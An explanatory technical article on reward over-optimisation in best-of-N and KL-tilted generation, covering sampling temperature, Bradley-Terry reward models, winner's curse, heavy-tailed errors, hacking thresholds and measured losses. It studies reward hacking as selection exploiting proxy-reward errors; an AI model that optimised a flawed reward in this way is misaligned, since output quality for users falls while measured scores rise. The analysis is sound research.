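# Reward over-optimisation and sampling temperature in reward-guided text generation

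## How a reward model guides a language model's output

Reward-guided text generation steers a language model without retraining it. The language model, here called the base model, generates possible outputs. A second model, the reward model, gives each one a score meant to predict its quality, and a selection rule favours outputs with high scores. The usual alternative is to train the base model on the reward by reinforcement learning. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) point out in *ARGS* that this training is resource-intensive and can be unstable, and that developers must repeat it whenever they change the reward model.

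The reward model's score is a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward, which is the quality people care about. Optimising more strongly for the proxy raises it, but past some point can lower the true reward. This is over-optimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking.

### Sampling one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

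p(i) = exp(z(i) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / τ)

Here z(i) is the score of token i and τ is the sampling temperature. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one different draw can change the rest of an output. Reward guidance depends on this variety, because selecting outputs by reward only has an effect when the outputs differ.

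Take three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0.

| τ | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Changing τ changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. As τ approaches 0, the top token takes all the probability and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time. Small differences at one step add up over an answer. If these probabilities held for ten steps, the least likely token would appear at least once in 15% of answers at τ = 0.5, 61% at τ = 1 and 87% at τ = 2. Values used in practice are mostly below the highest in this table. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) treats 0.6 as the default and tests nothing above 1.2 in its main experiments.

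### Training a reward model from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score a single answer, so reward models usually learn from pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labellers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better. Their published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarise and added a final layer that outputs a single number.

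The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The training loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

When the two answers have equal scores, the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, which *OR Else* (2026) notes is the same as for a coin flip. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability of that preference is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences.

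The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave it unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. (Stiennon's team shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.) Developers therefore test a reward model by how often it ranks the better answer first. Khanov and colleagues trained a reward model on 112,000 examples of helpful and harmless dialogue, and it ranked 74.58% of validation pairs correctly. A small reward model in *OR Else* ranked 60–61% of pairs correctly, even among those it had trained on.

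Part of a reward model's error comes from its labels. In the summarisation study, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the reward model had no single standard to learn. Error also arises because the training pairs cover only some kinds of text. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes a much larger reward model, with 72 billion parameters and 82,000 preference pairs. When its developers used that kind of score to train a language model on prompts unlike those pairs, misleading rewards often made the training unstable or made it collapse. Smaller reward models in the same project tended to track an answer's style more than its overall quality.

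*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that more closely resembles actual use. In most of its tasks, a reward model must pick the one good answer from four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The best of over 100 models averaged 84.1% across six domains but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". In that domain, it ranked a wrong answer first about a third of the time, even with only three wrong answers to choose from.

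### Best-of-N

The simplest form of guidance is best-of-N, which works as follows:

1. Draw N complete answers to the same prompt from the base model, independently of one another.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the rest.

With N = 1, best-of-N is ordinary sampling. Suppose N = 4 and the answers score −0.3, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Best-of-N returns the second answer, which scores 0.2 higher than the fourth. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would prefer the second answer to the fourth only 55% of the time, but best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.2 or by 10.

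Because best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank, the probability that it returns a given answer can be written exactly. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula for the case without tied scores. If F(y) is the chance that one draw from the base model scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-N returns y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. The chance of getting an answer from the top 1% of the base model's outputs, as ranked by the proxy reward, is therefore 1 − 0.99^N, which is 4% for N = 4, 15% for N = 16 and 92% for N = 256. At N = 256, almost all the answers a user sees come from a part of the distribution that the base model alone reaches in only 1% of draws.

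### The KL penalty and the tilted distribution

Best-of-N has no explicit goal beyond picking the top score. Theoretical work usually compares it with the solution of an optimisation problem that does state one: raise the reward without moving far from the base model. The measure of movement is the KL divergence. For a guided distribution q and a base model p,

KL(q‖p) = the average, over answers y drawn from q, of log(q(y) / p(y))

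It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as q favours answers that p makes unlikely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The objective is to choose q so as to maximise

average reward under q − (1/β) × KL(q‖p)

The number β is the selection sharpness, and a smaller β means a stronger penalty for moving away from the base model. Stiennon and colleagues used such a penalty in reinforcement learning to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model had seen in training. The second reason also applies when guiding a language model without training it, since the reward model's scores are least trustworthy on text unlike its training data.

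The problem has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(β r(y)) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If q* is the tilted distribution, the objective equals (1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(q‖q*). The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and reaches 0 only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

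Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with base probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| β | Answer with reward 0 | Answer with reward 1 | Answer with reward 2 | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 1.69 |

Adding a constant to all three rewards would change nothing, because normalising by Z cancels it. Doubling the rewards would have the same effect as doubling β. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and comparing values across papers is unreliable unless that scale is the same.

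With three answers, Z is a short sum. But real answers are sequences of tokens, and Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000. Writing the answer token by token does not avoid the problem, because the correct probability for even the next token requires a sum over every possible continuation, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Exact sampling is therefore infeasible for a language model, and practical methods approximate the tilted distribution from a limited number of draws.

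One approximation, soft best-of-N, draws N answers as before but then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(β r). At β = 0 it ignores the scores, and as β grows it approaches best-of-N. For a fixed β, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) credits this result to Verdun and colleagues.

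Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that ordinary best-of-N also approaches the tilted distribution as outputs grow longer, if each token is independent of the ones before it and the reward is a sum over tokens. Real language models do not meet the first condition. The theorem helps to explain why such a crude method competes well with reinforcement learning, but it does not guarantee that the two distributions will match for a particular model and N.

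### How far best-of-N moves the output

A short formula limits the distance between best-of-N and the distribution that supplies its candidates:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

| N | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Highest possible win rate against one ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

The last column is N/(N + 1), a second bound from Beirami and colleagues. It bounds the win rate as measured by the proxy reward, so the answers can be worse even at a 99.6% win rate. At large N, each doubling of the number of candidates adds only about 0.69 nats to the KL bound but doubles the computation needed to generate them.

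Earlier papers commonly treated the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound and gave an example in which it greatly overestimates the KL. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. As N grows, best-of-N approaches always returning the better output, so the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 4.55 nats at N = 256 and keeps rising with N. It is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, which makes a repeat among the N draws unlikely. This condition often holds for long free-form answers but often fails for short or multiple-choice ones.

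At a very low sampling temperature τ, the N candidates are nearly identical, so the true KL stays near 0 whatever N is. The formula measures KL from the distribution that produced the candidates, so it leaves out any shift caused by changing τ. Two experiments with the same N but different τ can therefore have the same formula value but lie at different distances from the base model at τ = 1.

### Four settings, two of them called temperature

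Reward-guided generation has four main settings. The number of candidates to choose from, N, determines most of the compute required. The sampling temperature, τ, determines how varied the candidates are. The selection sharpness, β, determines how strongly selection favours candidates with higher reward scores. The guidance interval is the amount of text generated between uses of the reward model, which is a whole answer in best-of-N but can be a block, a sentence or a single token. Together, these settings determine sample efficiency, the quality reached for a given number of generated candidates or tokens.

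Both τ and the inverse of β go by the name "temperature" in the literature. The shared name has a reason: each divides a score before an exponential turns it into a probability. But the scores are different ones. Raising τ flattens the base model's own preferences among tokens and brings in answers it would otherwise seldom write. Raising 1/β flattens the preference for high rewards and leaves the candidates as they are. The symbols overlap as well:

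| Work | Symbol and name | In the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | T, sampling temperature | τ |
| *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* | β, temperature | 1/β |
| Khalaf and colleagues | λ, both "temperature parameter" and "inverse temperature" | β |
| Wang and colleagues | α, inverse temperature of the base model; β, tilt | roughly 1/τ; β |
| Khanov and colleagues | τ, temperature | τ and 1/β together |

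The confusion persists in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), which introduces the weight on the KL penalty as "a temperature".

Wang and colleagues raise the probability of a whole answer to the power α and then renormalise over all answers. Dividing token scores by the temperature τ renormalises at every step instead, so α matches 1/τ exactly only for one-token answers. ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, adds the reward, multiplied by a weight w, to the base model's score for each candidate token. Its random version divides the total by τ before sampling. Halving τ therefore sharpens the base model's preferences and also doubles the effective reward weight β, from w/τ to 2w/τ, so a change in output quality alone is not enough to tell which of the two caused it.

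## Why selecting harder on an imperfect reward can lower quality

An answer's proxy reward is its true quality plus an error. Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest proxy reward, which favours positive errors as well as real quality. The chosen answer's reward therefore overstates its quality on average, even if the reward model's errors average zero over all answers. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions of oil-drilling rights in which the highest bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the oil in the ground.

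Suppose all candidates are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner then has an average error of 1.03 with 4 candidates and 2.51 with 100, but its quality stays the same. So the winner's curse inflates the score but does not by itself make the answer worse. Over-optimisation occurs only if the highest-scoring answers are worse, on average, than answers with somewhat lower scores.

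Ranks make this condition precise. Let u be an answer's proxy rank, the share of the base model's answers that score below it, and let m(u) be the average true quality of answers at that rank. If no scores tie, the base model's answers spread evenly over the ranks from 0 to 1, and the highest of N ranks has density N u^(N−1). This gives

expected quality of best-of-N = ∫₀¹ m(u) × N u^(N−1) du

The winner's average rank is N/(N+1), or 0.99 for N = 100, so at large N only the top end of m(u) matters. Quality there may keep rising, fall back to the base model's average or drop below it, depending on how often very large errors occur and whether the errors are related to quality.

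### Independent, light-tailed errors

If quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, their sum, the proxy reward, has a standard deviation of √2. The highest proxy reward among 100 samples then averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of this total on average, so the selected sample's true quality averages about 1.77.

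| N | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | Quality with an error-free reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gains shrink but never reverse, and a noisier reward model makes them smaller still. If the errors have standard deviation s, the true quality is the error-free figure divided by √(1 + s²). For s = 3 and N = 100, the true quality is 0.79.

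*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) shows that when errors are normally distributed, the winner's average error grows without limit as N increases. The paper calls this average the hacking gap and treats it as a measure of reward hacking. In the table, however, the gap and the true quality are equal and grow together, so a widening gap does not by itself show that answers are getting worse.

Independent errors are even less harmful for the tilted distribution. Its factor exp(β × reward) equals exp(β × quality) × exp(β × error), so the tilt acts on quality and error separately. Average quality at a given β is therefore the same as with an error-free reward, but the errors increase the KL divergence. If quality and error are both standard normal, tilting raises average quality to β with a KL divergence of β² nats, twice that of an error-free reward. At 4 nats, average quality is 2, compared with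 2.83 for an error-free reward.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality under the tilted distribution grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They prove the same for a rule that accepts any answer above a cut-off score, provided that the error's tail is thin enough: as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 must shrink to zero relative to the chance of an error above t. Normal errors meet this condition. For example, a standard normal error is about 2% as likely to exceed 4 as to exceed 3.

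### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, as a power law such as 1/x³ does. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. If only the errors are heavy-tailed, the highest scores go to answers of ordinary quality with enormous errors.

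Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the cut-off score rises, the average quality of the answers above it returns to the base model's average. The theorem assumes that error and quality are independent, that average quality is finite and that the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of quality. The result extends to best-of-N. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from all the answers that would beat it, so the runner-up's score acts as a cut-off that rises with N.

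For example, suppose quality is standard normal and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1. The errors average 1.5 rather than zero, but shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

| Cut-off score | Share of answers above it | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.004% | 0.10 |

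As selection gets harder, average quality rises from the base level of 0 and then falls back towards it. To score above 5 with the smallest possible error, an answer needs a quality above 4, which happens about once in 30,000 draws, while an error above 5 happens once in 125. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from the same additive model. With normal errors, the paper finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. With power-law errors that have a thicker tail than quality, the correlation between score and quality becomes negative among the top scores.

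Heavy tails also make the KL penalty ineffective, because a model can gain a very high average reward while hardly changing its behaviour. With the same error distribution, raising the probability of an error above 100 from one in a million to one in 100 increases the average proxy reward by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of an error above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 also adds about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only 0.002 nats. In both cases quality stays at the base level. Kwa and colleagues prove that, by going further out in the tail, a model can reach any average reward at any KL divergence above zero. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the reward rises like this but quality is no better than the base model's.

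Best-of-N cannot exploit the tail so efficiently, because it multiplies the probability of any answer by at most N. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies sub-Weibull rewards, whose tails shrink at least about as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. It shows that best-of-N's average reward is then at most of order (log N)^(1/θ), and concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart. But limiting the reward does not guarantee quality. Sub-Weibull tails with θ below 1 are still heavy, and if only the errors have them, the cut-off theorem applies and quality still drifts back to the base level. The bound does not cover power laws, whose tails are even heavier.

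One possible defence is to compress the scores into a bounded range. Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can distort the goal when real payoffs are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, where rare huge gains and losses matter. Compressing the scores smoothly does not change which answer best-of-N picks, because the answers stay in the same order, but a hard cap makes all the answers above it tie, so best-of-N picks among them at random.

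Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 short texts that a chat model wrote at τ = 1. On the chat model's texts, the scores of the larger reward model, Starling, looked roughly normal and so light-tailed. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The team then used an automated search to find token sequences with extreme scores. A chat model that produced the best of these in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from its original distribution, but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Best-of-N would need about 1.7 million candidates for its KL bound to reach that value. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so it could have missed a heavy tail, but these results are not evidence that heavy tails are the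 usual cause of over-optimisation.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found true quality falling under strong optimisation because error and quality are not independent. They give an example in which selection fails even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 receive normal errors with variance 4, and all other answers are scored accurately. An accurately scored answer reaches 6 about once in a billion draws, whereas about one in 160 answers in the middle range has an error above 5, which is enough to bring an answer of quality 1 to the same score. Almost all the top scores therefore go to mediocre answers. As selection gets stronger, the quality of the selected answers approaches 1, because answers at the top of the middle range need the smallest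 error to reach a high score. The paper gives this limit as 0, but its argument still holds, because quality levels off instead of growing indefinitely as it would with independent errors.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

Quality drops below the base level when the answers with the highest scores are bad ones. Suppose that true quality equals the proxy rank u up to 0.95 and is 0 above that. The reward model orders 95% of answers perfectly and is completely wrong about the 5% it likes best. The expected quality of best-of-N is then

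∫₀^0.95 u × N u^(N−1) du = N/(N+1) × 0.95^(N+1)

| N | Average proxy rank of the winner | Chance that the winner is in the top 5% | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 51% | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 92% | 0.07 |

With a few candidates, selection mostly removes poor answers, and quality rises. As N grows, the selected answer comes from the worthless 5% more often. From N = 14 onwards, it is worse than a single ordinary answer, even though its proxy rank is still rising.

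The usual test of a reward model would give little warning of this. The model ranks two random answers correctly whenever neither comes from the top 5%, which is 90% of the time. That is far better than the 74.58% that Khanov's team measured for theirs. A reward model that orders the top half of answers perfectly but puts the bottom half in random order gets slightly fewer pairs right, 88%, yet best-of-50 with this model reaches a quality of 0.98. The difference comes from where the mistakes fall. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on reward models for training, similarly argues, against earlier analyses that relied on average error, that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers.

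Average error limits the damage at small N, but the limit loosens as N grows. *Privacy Without Regret* cites a result on best-of-N's regret, which is its shortfall in true reward. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers, the regret can be of order ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1. An error of 0.5 on 4% of answers gives this ε, and so does an error of 1 on 1% of answers. In the second case, if the affected answers are worthless and outrank all the others, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time. Adding candidates can therefore degrade performance, as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* notes. Pessimistic selection is meant to prevent this by lowering scores that may be too high.

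### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues call the point at which true reward stops rising and begins to fall the hacking threshold. For best-of-N, treating N as a continuous number, the threshold is a solution of

∫₀¹ m(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

The left side is the derivative of expected quality with respect to N. In the example with the worthless top 5%, the solution is N = 3.94, so 4 is the best whole number. Khalaf's team use a smoother example, in which quality at rank u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). Quality peaks at a rank of 0.92 and falls to zero at the top. Expected quality is then proportional to N/((N + 12)(N + 13)), which is highest at N = 12 and N = 13. With a real reward model, m(u) is unknown, so their HedgeTune method estimates the threshold from a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards.

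The threshold depends on measuring quality by average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that this average may not be meaningful in many practical settings. A method that gives a slightly better answer 99 times in 100 and a disastrous one otherwise can lower the average while winning nearly every comparison, so the choice of measure can change which method looks better.

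### How many times quality can change direction

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem about methods they call greedy, in which raising a setting always shifts probability towards answers with higher proxy rewards. Best-of-N is one such method, with N as the setting. Under the theorem, expected true reward has at most one turning point as the setting increases. If so, a developer who raised N until quality began to fall could be sure that raising it further would not improve quality again.

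The published proof requires true reward only to be bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere. The team's NeurIPS 2025 slides repeat the theorem informally and add no condition on true reward. Under these conditions the theorem is false. Let quality be 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.8 and for ranks above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. The expected quality of best-of-N is

0.8^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N

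Quality is 0.30 at N = 1, 0.39 at N = 2, 0.03 at N = 20 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. At moderate N, selection picks bad answers that score higher than the good ones in the middle of the reward range. It needs hundreds of candidates to regularly find the excellent answers at the very top. The sharp jumps in quality don't cause this pattern, since smoothing them slightly would barely change these figures.

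The proof misapplies a theorem by Samuel Karlin. Suppose a fixed function of u is averaged under each distribution in a suitable family, such as those of best-of-N for different N. By Karlin's theorem, the average changes sign no more often as N varies than the function does as u varies. The proof applies this to m(u) × (1/N + log u), whose average is the derivative of expected quality. For any one N, this function changes sign at most once as u increases. But the theorem requires the same function for every N, and this one contains N.

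For best-of-N, integration by parts repairs the argument. If m(u) is smooth, the derivative of expected quality also equals

∫₀¹ m′(u) × (−log u) × u^N du

where m′(u) is the slope of m(u). Here N appears only in the weight u^N, so Karlin's theorem does apply. As N increases, expected quality changes direction at most as often as m(u) does as the rank increases.

When m(u) has a single peak, at rank p, quality keeps falling once it starts to fall. Ranks below p contribute positively to the derivative and ranks above p negatively. Dividing the integral by p^N leaves its sign unchanged and turns the weight into (u/p)^N, which shrinks with N below the peak and grows above it. As N increases, the positive part can only get smaller and the negative part can only get larger in magnitude, so a negative derivative stays negative.

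The theorem therefore holds for best-of-N if average quality, m(u), changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking. Quality can then rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues call the last of these reward grokking. In the example with the worthless top 5%, m(u) changes direction once, and expected quality has one turning point in N. In the counterexample, m(u) rises, falls and rises again, and so does expected quality as N grows.

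In the counterexample, a developer who stopped increasing N when quality first declined would choose N = 2, with a quality of 0.39, and miss the 0.63 available at N = 1,000. The same mistake can happen even when every prompt satisfies the corrected condition, because developers usually choose one N for many prompts. Suppose that on half the prompts the good answers are those ranked between 0.5 and 0.8, and on the other half only those ranked above 0.999. Each half gives a curve with at most one turning point. Their average is half the counterexample's curve, so quality falls from 0.20 at N = 2 to 0.02 at N = 20, then rises to 0.32 at N = 1,000.

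## Measured losses as the number of candidates grows

Researchers have to measure whether quality falls at large N, because it depends on the reward model's errors among the answers it scores highest. This requires reliable judgements of many answers to many prompts, and human judgements are expensive. Most experiments therefore use a cheaper judge, such as a larger reward model, a simulated annotator, a hidden set of software tests or a physics simulator.

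### A larger reward model as the judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. This gold model scored pairs of answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter base model, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, ran best-of-N with each proxy, and scored the selected answers with the gold model. Gold scoring took so few resources that they could test N up to 60,000.

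The gold reward rose and then fell as N grew, a pattern that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls a common trend in best-of-N. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the base model's average reward set to 0, the curves fit

gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, not derived from theory, and this β is unrelated to selection sharpness. The team chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats). It then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

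Under the formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). It returns to the base level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Since KL grows only with the logarithm of N, the reward falls slowly as candidates are added. If the peak were at 4 nats, or about 147 candidates, the reward would return to the base level at 16 nats, or about 24 million candidates.

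Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher peaks. A larger base model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. More training data also helped, though α and β followed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

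Larger proxies did better when they shared a design and training data, but size is a less reliable advantage among published reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other exploited a known weakness. Their average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of weakness. On one type, a 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time.

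### How much quality the training data can support

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts at τ = 1. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across the values of N they tested.

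This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the two forms fit almost equally well. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. Returns therefore diminish quickly. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by 40%.

A simple model explains this. Suppose the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain over the base model is at most

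σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence. The K term limits what any selection method can gain by moving that far from the base model. The other term limits what the data can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and they give no information about the rest. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), selecting harder cannot raise this limit.

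In this model, quality can level off without falling because the proxy in the proof is the best estimate the data allow. A real reward model can be worse than that estimate, and quality can then fall. The fitted law describes only the height of each peak, not the losses past it.

### Inconsistent labels

The gold models in these main experiments gave perfectly consistent labels, unlike people. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested how much inconsistent labelling matters. They built simulated annotators by prompting OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, and also collected choices from crowdworkers. They fine-tuned their base model, LLaMA 7B, on 10,000 instructions and trained the reward model on answers to another 10,000. They measured quality as the win rate against an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, on 805 instructions.

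To imitate human inconsistency, the team randomly flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the simulated labels. The lowest rate at which quality fell at large N was 25%, and the best N was about 16. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that 25% is close to the disagreement rate in real preference data. Without flipped labels, the win rate kept rising with N even when the labels came from a pool of 13 different simulated annotators, so random inconsistency mattered more than differences between annotators.

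Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, and the peak still grew with the amount of data. One possible reason is that their method flipped labels mostly when two answers had similar gold rewards, whereas Dubois and colleagues flipped labels at the same rate whether the choice was clear or close. The largest dataset Aouad and colleagues used was also about 30 times the size of AlpacaFarm's.

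Training on human labels also produced over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm, but the published win rates suggest that raising the number of candidates in best-of-N from 16 to 1024 brought no benefit and did little harm. Human judges gave the base model a win rate of 44%, best-of-16 51% and best-of-1024 50.7%, with an error of about 1.8 points.

Selection also made the answers longer. The base model's answers averaged 278 characters, and selecting with the reward model trained on human labels raised the average to 565 for best-of-16 and 680 for best-of-128. The crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour length.

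### What a gold model can and cannot show

Dubois and colleagues also used a single GPT-4 prompt both to label the training data and to judge the results. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%). Yet this experiment showed no over-optimisation. It also rated best-of-1024 well above a model trained by reinforcement learning, while human judges preferred the reinforcement learning model. The GPT-4 annotator was much more consistent than people, which made its preferences easier for a reward model to learn. A judge can therefore match human choices on ordinary pairs and still produce the wrong curve at large N.

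A gold model can measure how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, so it is useful for comparing proxy sizes, amounts of data or values of N under controlled conditions. But it cannot reveal errors that it shares with the proxy, and selecting for such an error looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between the gold labels and what people want, and that reward models' errors may be correlated.

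In one of their examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" In one run, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48, and best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. The measured quality rose even though the answer was worse. Errors in the gold model can also make the experiment record a loss that did not happen, if the proxy correctly favours an answer that the gold model underrates.

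Automatic marking of mathematics can also overstate accuracy. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marks with manual ones and found this error across different values of N. Drawing more candidates did not remove it.

### Tests that only pass or fail

Programmers often check generated code with unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and accept or reject it. They usually keep sampling until a program passes. If the tests miss a mistake, a wrong program can pass, which is called a false positive. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens on two sets of programming problems. They used each set's original tests to select programs and a much larger hidden set of tests to decide which programs were correct.

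Even with unlimited attempts, accuracy on a problem cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models. Many of them could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they generated.

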